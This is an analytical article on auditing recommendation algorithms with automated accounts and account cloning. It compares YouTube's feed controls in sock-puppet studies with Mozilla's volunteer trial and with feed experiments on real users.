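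Each account then repeated one strategy for 40 rounds. Some accounts deleted the most recent video from their history or disliked one they had watched. Others pressed "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a homepage video from a listed channel, or opened the video and pressed "Dislike". If the homepage showed no such video, they only refreshed it, so they could end up acting in far fewer than 40 rounds. Another group watched politically neutral news, and a control group only refreshed the homepage.

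The table shows the on-topic share of the homepage before and after the 40 rounds for these arms, which had matched viewing lists. The shares are averages over the four topics. Liu and colleagues calculated the relative change for each topic separately, then averaged the results.

| Arm | Share before | Share after | Average relative change | Final gap to only refreshing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the page | 26 percent | 34 percent | +32 percent | |
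| "Not interested" | 28.5 percent | 3.5 percent | −88 percent | −30.5 points |
| Delete videos from history | 26.5 percent | 7 percent | −77 percent | −27 points |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5 percent | 18 percent | −49 percent | −16 points |
| Dislike watched videos | 26.5 percent | 14.5 percent | −45 percent | −19.5 points |
| Watch neutral news | 26 percent | 16 percent | −38 percent | −18 points |
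| Dislike recommended videos | 30 percent | 20 percent | −30 percent | −14 points |

Clicking "Not interested" brought the average share of on-topic videos below the 7 percent the accounts had seen before watching anything on their topic. It also reduced on-topic videos from channels the accounts had not rejected. None of the remaining on-topic videos came from a rejected channel, and few came from new channels.

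"Don't recommend channel" worked more narrowly. Videos from rejected channels almost vanished, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16 to 24 percent of the homepage. The paper's breakdown by channel gives on-topic totals up to six percentage points higher than its main table, so small differences in either mean little. For someone who is tired of a whole subject rather than one creator, "Not interested" is the better option.

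For the accounts that deleted their history, 40 deletions removed nearly everything they had watched. The share fell to zero for the political left and the alt-right. For antitheism it fell only from 32 to 24 percent, still about twice the 11 percent that accounts assigned to this topic had seen at the start. Each figure is based on 50 recommendations, so some of that difference may be chance. Deleting a view could also fail to immediately undo everything the recommender inferred from it. Chandio and colleagues found that clearing the history significantly changed the popularity and subject matter of recommendations, but they explicitly do not claim that a cleared account is equivalent to a new one.

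No strategy had a significant effect on the sidebar of pages where videos play. Among accounts that pressed "Not interested" on antitheist videos, for instance, the share of antitheist videos in the sidebar went from 40 to 48 percent. The researchers always measured the sidebar beside the same video, which was on the unwanted topic. Tomlein and colleagues had reduced conspiracy videos in the sidebar, but they took their final measurement beside a video that debunked the conspiracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that the video on the screen may affect the sidebar more than anything the account did earlier.

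### Before and after, or side by side

Liu and colleagues used matched lists to compare the arms with each other, but their significance tests compared each arm only with itself, before and after the 40 rounds. These tests have the same weakness as Ines's two counts of her own feed.

In this experiment, comparing results before and after probably understates the effect of the controls. Among accounts that only refreshed the page, the topic's share rose from 26 to 34 percent, perhaps because YouTube had not fully processed their viewing when the researchers took the earlier measurement. The increase is less than two standard errors, so it could also be chance. If the rise was real, every other arm was working against a rising share. Watching neutral news lowered the share by 10 points over time, but left it 18 points below that of the accounts that only refreshed the page.

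The ranking also depends on the comparison used. "Don't recommend channel" ranks third by relative change but fifth by its final gap to the control arm, because its accounts happened to start with the highest share. Subtracting the starting differences from that gap would put it back in third place. The order of the strategies in the middle of the table is therefore uncertain.

The tests used five accounts per topic and strategy, which leaves little room for a significant result. Liu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in the five accounts by size and checks whether they mostly go in the same direction. If the strategy had no effect, each account would be equally likely to go up or down, so the probability of all five falling would be 1 in 32, or 0.031, which is the smallest p-value an exact one-sided test can give. The smallest for a two-sided test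 is 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

Under the one-sided version of the test, a single account moving the wrong way makes the result non-significant. Significance therefore depends more on whether the accounts move in the same direction than on how far they move. Disliking watched alt-right videos lowered the alt-right share by 16 points, from 20 to 4 percent, but this change was not significant, while watching neutral news produced a significant drop of 10 points in the share of political-right videos.

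A matched test would pair each account that used a feed control with the account in the control arm that had watched the same list. This gives only five pairs within one topic, but up to 20 across all four. If "Not interested" had no effect, the account that used it would end with the lower share in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time. The paper's table gives averages rather than results for individual pairs, so readers cannot run this test from it.

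The averages still allow a rough check. Each figure for one topic and arm comes from 50 recommendations, ten per account. At the end, the accounts that pressed "Not interested" were below the control arm by 22, 36, 24 and 40 points in the four topics. Even with an intraclass correlation of 0.05, each gap is at least about 2.5 standard errors. Clustering increases the standard errors less here than in the TikTok study because each account contributes ten recommendations rather than 200.

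The evidence that "Not interested" beats deletion is much weaker, although Liu and colleagues call the button "a clear winner". Over all topics, 3.5 percent against 7 percent is about 7 videos against 14 out of 200, and chance could easily produce that difference. The difference also comes entirely from antitheism and the political right, since the two strategies tied on the alt-right and deletion did better on the political left. Within a single topic, two arms with shares near 30 percent would have to differ by about 18 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

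The same buttons may be much less effective for real users. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Not interested" prevented 11 percent of bad recommendations and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent. Among the automated accounts, "Not interested" was the more effective of the two.

### What has changed on YouTube

Later research is relevant to both experiments but did not repeat them. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction, now part of YouTube's production system, that adjusts the recommender's scores according to how familiar a video's creator and genre are to the user. In live tests, people spent a smaller share of their time on familiar content and a larger share on content new to them. An abandoned interest might therefore fade faster today than in 2023, but the tests measured viewing in general and did not track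 topics that users had dropped.

Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, is more like TikTok than the YouTube homepage is. In April 2025, Mosnar and colleagues wrote that there were no audits of Shorts, but two studies followed that July. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that accounts received more videos on a geopolitical theme when they watched relevant videos for longer, and that broad themes such as China persisted better than narrow ones such as the South China Sea dispute. Shortening watch times could therefore distort an experiment on Shorts, even though it seems tolerable on ordinary YouTube.

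*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. After the first step, the recommendations shifted sharply from these subjects to entertainment. A before-and-after comparison on Shorts could therefore make a feed control look more effective than it is. On the homepage in 2022, by contrast, the topic's share had, if anything, risen without any action. Auditors cannot assume which way recommendations will drift, so they need an idle arm, which takes no action, to measure it.

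YouTube's controls are also changing. Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025) describes a test that merges "Dislike" and "Not interested" into one button. The 2022 experiment tested them in separate arms, with very different results on the homepage. YouTube has also introduced a custom feed, which users create by typing what they want to see. According to PPC Land, it runs alongside the standard homepage and does not modify it. However, YouTube adds videos watched in the custom feed to the ordinary watch history, where they may influence the main recommendations.

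A repeat of the 2022 audit might also have to start differently. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) observed that the homepage stays empty until a visitor has watched at least one video, so its accounts, which were not signed in, each watched a sports video first. Deleting the history can now have a more drastic effect too. According to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, users who want no recommendations on the homepage should delete their watch history and turn it off.

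### How quickly does an interest go away?

Together, the two experiments suggest that how much an interest fades from YouTube's recommendations depends on the page and on what the user does. Refreshing the homepage 40 times did not make an interest fade. Watching 40 neutral videos lowered the on-topic share from 26 to 16 percent. That fits the forgetting experiment, where the homepage was slower to change and far-right videos had become rare but not disappeared after 90 centrist ones. Pressing "Not interested" whenever the topic appeared, for up to 40 rounds, removed almost all on-topic videos.

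Explicit rejection worked faster than a change of viewing habits, and pressing a button takes seconds, while watching a video takes minutes. The sidebar adapts quickly once the user plays something else, but rejecting a topic on the homepage has little effect on the recommendations beside a video on that topic.

The speeds apply to short periods of unusually consistent behaviour. Liu and colleagues' accounts completed both phases in less than six hours on average, and the accounts in the forgetting experiment never returned to a far-right video after the switch. Neither team tested whether the old topic would come back if the account watched videos about it again. When Kaplan and colleagues tried this on TikTok, the topic often did come back. If a topic disappears from the YouTube homepage, YouTube may have discarded the interest, or other signals may just be outweighing it for now.

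## How does cloning differ from other experiments with automated accounts?

Most sock puppet experiments do not copy an account's history. Researchers start with new accounts or train each account separately, and keep something else the same, such as the accounts' behaviour or the sites they have visited. What they keep the same determines which causes they can separate when the accounts later receive different content.

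### New accounts that differ in one respect

In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of new accounts on TikTok's website. Both accounts in a pair scrolled at the same time on the same computer, usually through about 90 posts per session. One account only scrolled, while the other also followed creators, liked posts or watched selected posts for a different length of time. Most pairs completed about 20 sessions, two a day.

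In eleven further pairs, the two accounts were identical, so any difference between their feeds was noise. About two-thirds of the posts differed even in these pairs, so a difference between feeds means little by itself. The researchers therefore measured how quickly the feeds in each pair diverged and compared that rate with the rate in the identical pairs. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points per session, in the share of posts that differed.

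| What one account did differently | Sessions of about 90 posts | All sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Changed how long it watched selected posts | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Liked posts | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Followed creators | 2.03 | 1.59 |

Following had the largest effect, even though the accounts that did it followed only one creator every other session, while some other accounts liked several posts every session. The order of liking and watching is less certain because it depends on which sessions are included. The paper's conclusion ranks watching slightly higher, but its abstract ranks liking higher. In sessions of about 150 posts, the identical pairs even diverged faster than the pairs with a liking account (1.01 points versus 0.88). In the 2025 repeat by Mosnar and colleagues, watching came first.

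Boeker and Urman tested location and language by comparing how many posts the accounts had in common, so the effects of these two factors can't be put on the same scale as those of the other factors. Accounts in the United States shared more posts with one another than with accounts in Canada, even though all used English. When accounts switched between the United States and Germany, their feeds changed with the location. Language mattered less, since accounts in the United States received mostly English posts whatever their language setting.

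Identical pairs are an easy way to measure noise, but an auditor needs to know how much the noise varies from pair to pair as well as its average level. Suppose one account in a pair likes posts, and the pair's feeds diverge faster than those of all eleven identical pairs. If likes had no effect, this would still happen one time in twelve. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 identical pairs.

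At the start, two new accounts match better than any clones, because neither has a history that could be copied inaccurately. They stop matching during the first session, because each account acts on its own feed and most of the posts in the two feeds differ. The recommender soon learns from different behaviour, even if neither account has liked anything. The identical pairs drifted apart steadily, which fits this explanation.

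Comparing a new account that likes posts with one that doesn't is still fair, because chance affects both accounts alike and any drift that the likes cause is part of their effect. But this comparison only measures the effect of liking posts from an account's first day. If two new accounts spend a month building up an interest, they no longer match by the time one of them starts to use a feed control. Cloning solves this problem. A pair of new accounts is better for studying how personalisation begins, such as how fast TikTok responds to a new user's likes, because there is no history to copy.

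### Agents that choose their own actions

Boeker and Urman's bots followed simple rules, such as liking any post with a hashtag from a list. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, a language model identified the topic of each video, but a fixed rule determined what the account did. Morosini and colleagues let a language model, GPT-4o, choose the actions.

The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The accounts represented 14 personas, written descriptions of a person's age, gender, location, race, education and political outlook. The researchers drew these traits from census data and a Pew Research Center survey. GPT-4o received each post with the persona, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

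The researchers randomly divided each persona's 80 accounts into four groups of 20. One group had profiles that matched the persona. Each of the other three groups had either a different birth date, a display name suggesting a different gender, or an internet address in a different place. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an agent could act as a 25-year-old while its profile gave its age as 55.

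The researchers compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. For each account, they subtracted the share of a given type of post, such as toxic posts, in the chronological feed from its share in the algorithmic feed. Averaged over all personas, the profile changes had little effect on this gap. An older age raised it by 0.8 percentage points for toxic posts and a more urban location lowered it by 1.6 points for polarising posts, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

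The results for individual personas were less uniform. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For all six types of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that no profile change had any effect. The effects had different signs, probably not just because some personas received an older profile and others a younger one. The pooled analysis took the direction of the change into account, so a consistent response to a higher age should have shown up there. The researchers treat the results by persona as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

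In this experiment, the agents follow the same rule of behaviour, but their histories can differ. If X shows different posts to an apparently older user, the agent reacts to those posts, and X then adjusts the feed in response. The measured effect includes both the initial difference and this feedback. The experiment may also miss part of the effect, because the agents chose whom to follow from X's suggestions before it began. If those suggestions depended on age, both feeds would change, and subtracting one from the other would hide some of the difference.

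### Can an auditor ask the same question twice?

Morosini and colleagues write that an outside auditor "cannot re-query the algorithm under modified inputs" and can only watch what happens to the accounts it runs. With direct access, an auditor could submit one user's history, see the recommendations, change a single entry and submit the history again.

Replay comes fairly close to this on TikTok, because an auditor can give several accounts the same history and fetch their recommendations without adding to it. Kaplan and colleagues could also generate valid records for arbitrary videos. In principle, they could have used these to edit a history, for example by changing one full view of a betting clip to a skip, but they did not try this.

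Replaying a recorded history repeats only the input. It cannot restore the recommender or the available videos to their state on the day of the recording, and the feed remains partly random. An auditor therefore has to replay the original and edited histories at the same time, each on several accounts. The method has not been shown to copy likes or searches, and X would need its own version of it.

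Replay could also separate two effects that are combined in the experiment on X. If clones had the same history but different stated ages, an immediate difference between their recommendations would show how the platform responds to age alone. Letting the clones browse afterwards would add the effect of feedback from their browsing.

### Which email triggered the advertisement?

*XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to test which email prompted an advertisement in Gmail, such as one for debt relief. It needs far fewer accounts than the obvious test, which removes a different email from each copy of the inbox and so takes as many accounts as there are emails.

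The software puts each email into a random selection of duplicate accounts and records which accounts receive the advertisement. If the advertisement keeps appearing in accounts that contain a certain email and hardly ever in the others, that email is the likely trigger.

Suppose that one of 51 emails triggers an advertisement, that each email has an even chance of being in any account, and that ten accounts show the advertisement. An irrelevant email has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of being in all ten. Among the 50 irrelevant emails, the expected number of such coincidences is about 0.05. With twice as many emails, one more account showing the advertisement would keep that number about the same. The number of accounts needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of emails. In practice, an advertisement doesn't reach every account that contains its trigger, so the method needs extra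 accounts. On Gmail, it needed 8 accounts for 2 emails and 21 for 51.

To check the method against a known answer, the researchers bought advertisements aimed at four obscure keywords, including "falconry" and "steampunk". The software traced all four to the right email. In larger tests on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube, it found more than 80 percent of the links between inputs and outputs, and more than 80 percent of the links it reported were correct.

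Similar inputs make it hard to tell which one led to a recommendation. If a cycling helmet and a pair of pedals both lead to the same recommendation, the accounts that receive it may have no single product in common. On Amazon, this problem reduced the share of links found to 30 percent, and treating similar products as one group raised it to 93 percent. The problem would be worse in a TikTok feed. The original cooking account in the cloning study had 89 cooking videos in its history, and probably no single video explains the next recommendation.

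Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, object that XRay finds correlations but does not test for causes. The objection applies more to XRay's analysis than to its experimental design. XRay assigns the emails at random, so a user's tastes cannot explain why an email and an advertisement appear together. But its calculations assume that accounts receive advertisements independently of one another, which is false if, for instance, an advertiser's daily budget runs out halfway through the experiment.

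Datta and colleagues instead compared randomly assigned groups of automated browsers that ran at the same time. In one experiment, all the browsers visited a dating site, and then one group deleted dating from the list of interests in Google's Ad Settings. Dating advertisements remained at the top for the group that kept the interest but not for the group that deleted it. This early experiment resembles cloning because both groups shared a history before only one used the control.

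In another experiment, they set the gender to male for one group and female for the other, then had both visit the same kind of job pages. The simulated men more often saw advertisements for a coaching service that promised high salaries. This experiment used simple scripts to separate visible traits from behaviour, ten years before Morosini and colleagues presented that separation as something existing audits fail to achieve. The variety of the behaviour and the number of accounts were new in the experiment on X.

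### Does a like outweigh a skip?

Suppose Ines likes one cooking video and skips another. Will she now see more cooking videos than if she had done neither? She has to spend some time on each video, so "neither" here means watching half of each one.

In viewing records from real users, likes seem to affect the feed more than skips do. Vombatkere and colleagues compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds with the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14 percent of videos and the second 3 percent, but the two groups skipped almost the same share within a second (11 and 9 percent). However, the method counts a video as personalised if, among other things, it shares a hashtag with one that the user recently liked, and it has no such rule for skips. People who like many videos will therefore tend to get a high personalisation score even if their likes don't affect what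 they are shown.

With new accounts, an auditor could run one pair in which an account adds likes and another in which an account replaces half-views with skips. The auditor would have to count cooking videos, because the speed at which two feeds drift apart doesn't show whether an account is getting more of them or fewer. In Boeker and Urman's data, watching random posts for 25 percent of their length made the feeds drift apart faster than watching them for 75 percent, which could reflect less interest rather than more. The pairs would show whether likes build an interest, but they could easily miss the effect of skips because a new account sees few cooking videos to begin with.

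The experiment with agents on X can't show how likes affect the feed, because every account with the same persona follows the same rule for liking. Comparing liked with ignored posts in the logs would not isolate the effect of a like, since agents like the posts that suit their persona. Researchers could instead run two groups of accounts with the same persona and carry out the chosen likes in only one group. The effect of quickly skipping a post is harder to test because each post stays on the screen while GPT-4o decides, which makes the viewing time depend on the model's speed.

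An auditor who borrowed **XRay's random placement** could take 20 cooking videos and assign a like, a skip or a half-view to each one at random in every account. XRay's own algorithm would not be suitable, because it assumes that an input makes an output more common, whereas a skip should make cooking videos rarer. A regression could estimate both effects:

on-topic share = a + b × (number of likes) − c × (number of skips).

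A like outweighs a skip if b is larger than c. The design is efficient because every account provides information about both actions. But all accounts must see the same 20 videos, which the For You page does not allow without replay.

With clones, the auditor starts with accounts that share an interest in cooking and divides them into four arms. For the next 20 cooking videos, the first arm watches half of each. The second does the same but also likes ten of them. The third skips ten and watches half of each of the others, and the fourth likes ten and skips the other ten. The auditor then fetches 200 recommendations for every account without scrolling. If the fourth arm gets more cooking recommendations than the first, likes outweigh skips for an account with this history. Comparing the second and third arms with the first shows how large the effects of liking and skipping are separately.

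Nobody has run this test on TikTok. Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping with watching but never with liking, partly to avoid influencing other users' feeds.

### When is cloning worth its cost?

| Design | What stays the same | What differs | What the comparison can show | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of new accounts | The empty history and most settings | One action or setting from the first day | Its effect on a new account, including feedback | Shows how personalisation begins |
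| Agents with fixed personas | The rule for choosing actions | The age, gender or location that the platform sees | The platform's response to that trait, including feedback | Covers many kinds of user |
| Duplicate accounts with random contents | The pool of emails, products or videos | Which account contains which items | Which item triggered an output | Tests many possible causes with few accounts |
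| Groups of browsers with shared browsing | The sites visited | One setting | Its effect on advertisements | Tests a control without copying an account's records |
| Clones | The recorded history up to a chosen point | Behaviour from then on | The effect of that behaviour on an account with this history | Tests actions that need an existing interest |

An auditor can also test a feed control fairly without cloning, by training many accounts separately on an interest and then assigning them to arms at random. Their histories would differ, but not systematically between arms. Cloning mainly makes the comparison more precise, because differences in history no longer add noise.

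The size of that advantage depends on how much the accounts vary. Suppose the on-topic share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among separately trained accounts and 5 among clones. By the usual formula, an audit would need about 16 trained accounts or 4 clones per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point effect at the 5 percent level. Both numbers should be slightly higher because the samples are so small. If clones vary almost as much as trained accounts, because most of the noise arises after the clones separate, copying the history saves very few accounts.

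Trained accounts also have the advantage that each has its own history, so a result from sixteen of them applies to more than one viewing record. For a single comparison on TikTok, running a few dozen trained accounts may well take less work than working out the app's message formats. Replay becomes worth that work when an auditor wants to test many controls from the same starting state, or needs to know what one control does to one particular history.

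Cloning is also unnecessary when the accounts only have to be broadly similar. Yan and Wu could train their 25 accounts separately because they were studying how TikTok personalises comment sections for users with different political leanings.

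## How does cloning compare with experiments on real users?

Sock-puppet accounts follow their instructions, so they can't show how well a feed control works for people who forget to use it, change their minds or watch what they had rejected. Researchers can find that out by giving the control to randomly chosen users. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, did this with the YouTube controls that Liu and colleagues had tested on automated accounts, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

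### Mozilla's trial of YouTube's controls

Ricks and McCrosky ran the trial from December 2021 to June 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations and video player. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six arms. In four arms, pressing the button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or the removal of the video from the watch history. In the placebo arm the button sent nothing, and the sixth arm had no added button.

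The researchers analysed data from 22,722 participants. Only 6,147 of them, about a third of those who had the button, ever used it to reject a video. This group rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each.

The researchers paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If someone rejected an anti-vaccine video, and YouTube then recommended a cat video and another anti-vaccine video, that made two pairs. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar under Mozilla's policy. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their answers estimated the similarity of the rest, about 163 million in all.

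Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports the model's estimate that about 2.3 percent of pairs in the placebo arm were bad. The researchers compared the controls using the pairs that people had judged. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, removing a video from the history 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. Mozilla called all the controls inadequate because even the best one prevented less than half of bad recommendations.

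"Don't recommend channel" did better at its literal task of stopping recommendations from a rejected channel. In the placebo arm, about 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel, compared with 0.1 percent in the arm that used this control. Mozilla could not rule out that some volunteers had gone back to a rejected channel themselves, but thought this unlikely to explain every case in which the channel was recommended again.

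The trial also lasted long enough to test whether the effect of the controls fades, which the TikTok study could not do. The researchers compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks, and later. Bad recommendations became rarer over time in every arm, but the effect of the controls did not change significantly.

The average rejected video contributed about 5,400 pairs, so a few heavy users could have dominated the results. To check for this, Mozilla also calculated rates for each rejected video and each participant, and found no meaningful differences.

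### Why did the two experiments disagree?

The table compares each feed control with a group that sent no rejections. In Mozilla's trial, that group was the placebo arm. In the sock-puppet experiment, it was the accounts that only refreshed the homepage.

| Control | Reduction in bad recommendations (Mozilla) | Reduction in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43 percent | 47 percent |
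| Remove from history | 29 percent | 79 percent |
| "Dislike" | 12 percent | 41 percent for recommended videos, 57 percent for watched ones |
| "Not interested" | 11 percent | 90 percent |

The two experiments had nearly the same results for "Don't recommend channel". Their results differed most for "Not interested", which was the weakest control for the volunteers and the strongest for the automated accounts. A good explanation has to account for this reversal as well as the weaker effects overall.

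Mozilla told volunteers that when its extension could not send the intended signal, it sent a dislike instead. YouTube offers "Not interested" only in the menu of a recommendation, so button presses on the video player probably became dislikes. That could explain why the two controls scored almost the same.

But "Don't recommend channel" is in the same menu and had the same fallback, and it prevented 43 percent. Let d be the fraction of presses that became dislikes, and suppose that the effects simply average. Even if every genuine press had prevented all bad recommendations,

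43 = 12d + 100(1 − d),

which gives a d of about 0.65. At least 35 percent of the presses must therefore have been genuine. If the same was true of "Not interested" and its real effect was 90 percent, the trial should have found a reduction of about 40 percent instead of 11.

The baselines also differed. The topic filled 34 percent of the homepage for accounts that only refreshed it, while only 2.3 percent of the placebo pairs were bad. When similar videos are that rare, a larger share of them may appear because they are popular with everyone, and rejecting one video would not remove those. But "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of bad pairs, so at least that many were avoidable, and "Not interested" prevented only about a quarter as many.

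The choice of measure doesn't explain much of the gap either. Mozilla counted videos similar to a rejected one, while Liu and colleagues counted everything from channels on a topic. If anything, pressing a button should most affect the videos closest to the rejected one, which would make the button look more effective in Mozilla's trial. Mozilla also included the sidebar, where no control had a significant effect for the automated accounts. However, the volunteers' controls worked only slightly better on the homepage, so leaving out the sidebar would not have closed the gap.

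The way Mozilla chose pairs for its research assistants to judge probably made the controls look slightly less effective. It selected many pairs that its model considered likely matches, so 22 percent of the judged pairs were bad. In such a sample, a control that prevents half of all bad recommendations would appear to prevent about 44 percent. Correcting for this would raise the figure for "Not interested" only from 11 to about 14 percent.

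The volunteers' freedom to watch similar videos and press YouTube's own buttons probably mattered more. Per 1,000 videos watched, participants without the extra button used YouTube's controls about 37 times, while those with it gave about 80 pieces of feedback through the extra button and YouTube's controls combined. If people in the placebo arm gave as much feedback as the average volunteer with the extra button, and used YouTube's controls as often as people without it, almost half of their feedback still reached YouTube. This would have made the arms more alike, but it does not explain why "Not interested" lost so much more of its effect than "Don't recommend channel".

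The explanation that fits best is that the automated accounts rejected far more videos relative to their viewing history than the volunteers did. The automated accounts had watched 40 videos on one topic and then applied a control for up to 40 rounds. Volunteers who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them, and many probably had years of viewing history. Removing 40 videos would empty an automated account's history, while removing five from a history of thousands would barely change it. "Not interested" may also be too weak to outweigh a long history unless the user presses it repeatedly, whereas blocking a channel takes one press regardless of the history's length.

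Mozilla drew a similar distinction, suggesting that users might see "Don't recommend channel" and removal from the history as instructions, and "Not interested" and "Dislike" as expressions of preference. This would explain both the reversed order and the weaker effects. The evidence is indirect, though, because neither team varied the number of button presses or the length of the history.

Cloning could test both. Researchers could start with clones that share the same history, press "Not interested" 0, 1, 5, 20 or 40 times on different clones, and then repeat the test with a history ten times as long. If the explanation is right, five presses should have little effect on the clones with the long history, while blocking a channel should work about equally well with either history.

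Until someone runs this test, the two results are best read as measuring different things. A few presses during ordinary use change little, while persistent rejection can nearly clear a topic from the homepage of an account with a short history. Mozilla acknowledged that it isn't clear whether a single press should suppress a whole topic.

### Do people know about the buttons?

An effective button helps only people who use it, and Liu and colleagues found in a survey that 44 percent of American YouTube users did not know about "Not interested." The survey also covered three other controls. They kept the 274 of 300 respondents who passed three attention checks and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult American users.

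| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos | Average rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94 percent | 38 percent | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56 percent | 83 percent | 3.4 |
| Delete from history | 51 percent | 54 percent | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35 percent | 81 percent | 4.1 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received unwanted recommendations, and the ratings come only from people who had used it. If awareness is the same among people who get unwanted recommendations, fewer than half of them have ever used "Not interested" to remove such videos (0.56 × 0.83 = 0.46).

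Users' ratings fit Mozilla's results better than they fit the results from the automated accounts. Users rated "Don't recommend channel" highest and deletion second, as in Mozilla's trial, and rated "Not interested" below both, though the difference between deletion and "Not interested" is within the margins of error. People may also rate "Don't recommend channel" highly because a channel's disappearance is easier to notice than a gradual decline in a topic.

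Making a control easier to reach may increase its use. Mozilla's button needed one click, while YouTube's own controls need at least two, and volunteers who had the button gave more than twice as much feedback as those without it. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave a very large amount of feedback. It became significant when the researchers included only participants with 50 or fewer submissions, but that result is weaker evidence than an ordinary significant result because the filter depends on the behaviour they were measuring.

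### Experiments that change the feed

Mozilla's extension changed the signals YouTube received. In other field experiments, researchers change what people see and measure how they respond. Much of this work studies affective polarization, the tendency to feel warmly towards one's own political party and coldly towards the other.

Meta ran several experiments on real users with academics during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment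 in which 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their views. Their exposure to uncivil language also fell, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These studies required Meta's cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) didn't need a platform's help for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X already let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

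Among the 1,206 participants who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 41 percent of those who switched held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 percent of those who did not. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization.

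Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and that people keep following them after switching it off. This could also help explain why Meta's experiments found no effect, since their participants had already used the algorithm.

Other researchers reorder the feed with a browser extension. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this with 1,256 X users in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an experiment that *Science* published in 2025. After three days without changes, the extension began sending each person's feed to a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For the next week, it moved these posts down for one group and inserted more of them for another, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

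On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Short surveys within the feed also found changes in anger and sadness, but these did not persist in the survey after the experiment. The experiment found no significant effect on time spent or on how often people shared or liked posts.

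*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, such as ones that promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. On average, the new rankings lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

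The effect on polarization is small and only barely established. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could well produce one result below the 5 percent threshold. All five rankings pointed in the same direction, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. If that group happened to become slightly more polarized, every ranking would look better.

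### What can people show that clones can't?

Cloning measures how a user's actions change the feed, while experiments on real users can also measure how a changed feed affects the user. Clones of Ines's account could show how many betting clips she would have avoided by pressing "Not interested", but not whether she would have placed fewer bets or been happier with what she saw instead.

Researchers can't safely infer satisfaction from the content of a feed. Stray and colleagues found that participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences, although the rankings promoted content meant to be constructive. The decline was largest for the ranking that added news and for one that replaced political posts with posts challenging stereotypes about the parties. Researchers also can't use clones to measure how much time people would spend on a feed, because the clones' instructions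 determine how long they watch and when they stop.

Experiments with people need large samples because people vary and the effects tend to be small. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each, by the usual formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. Comparing each person's answers before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces the sample needed, but people also drop out. More than 17,000 people installed their extension, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

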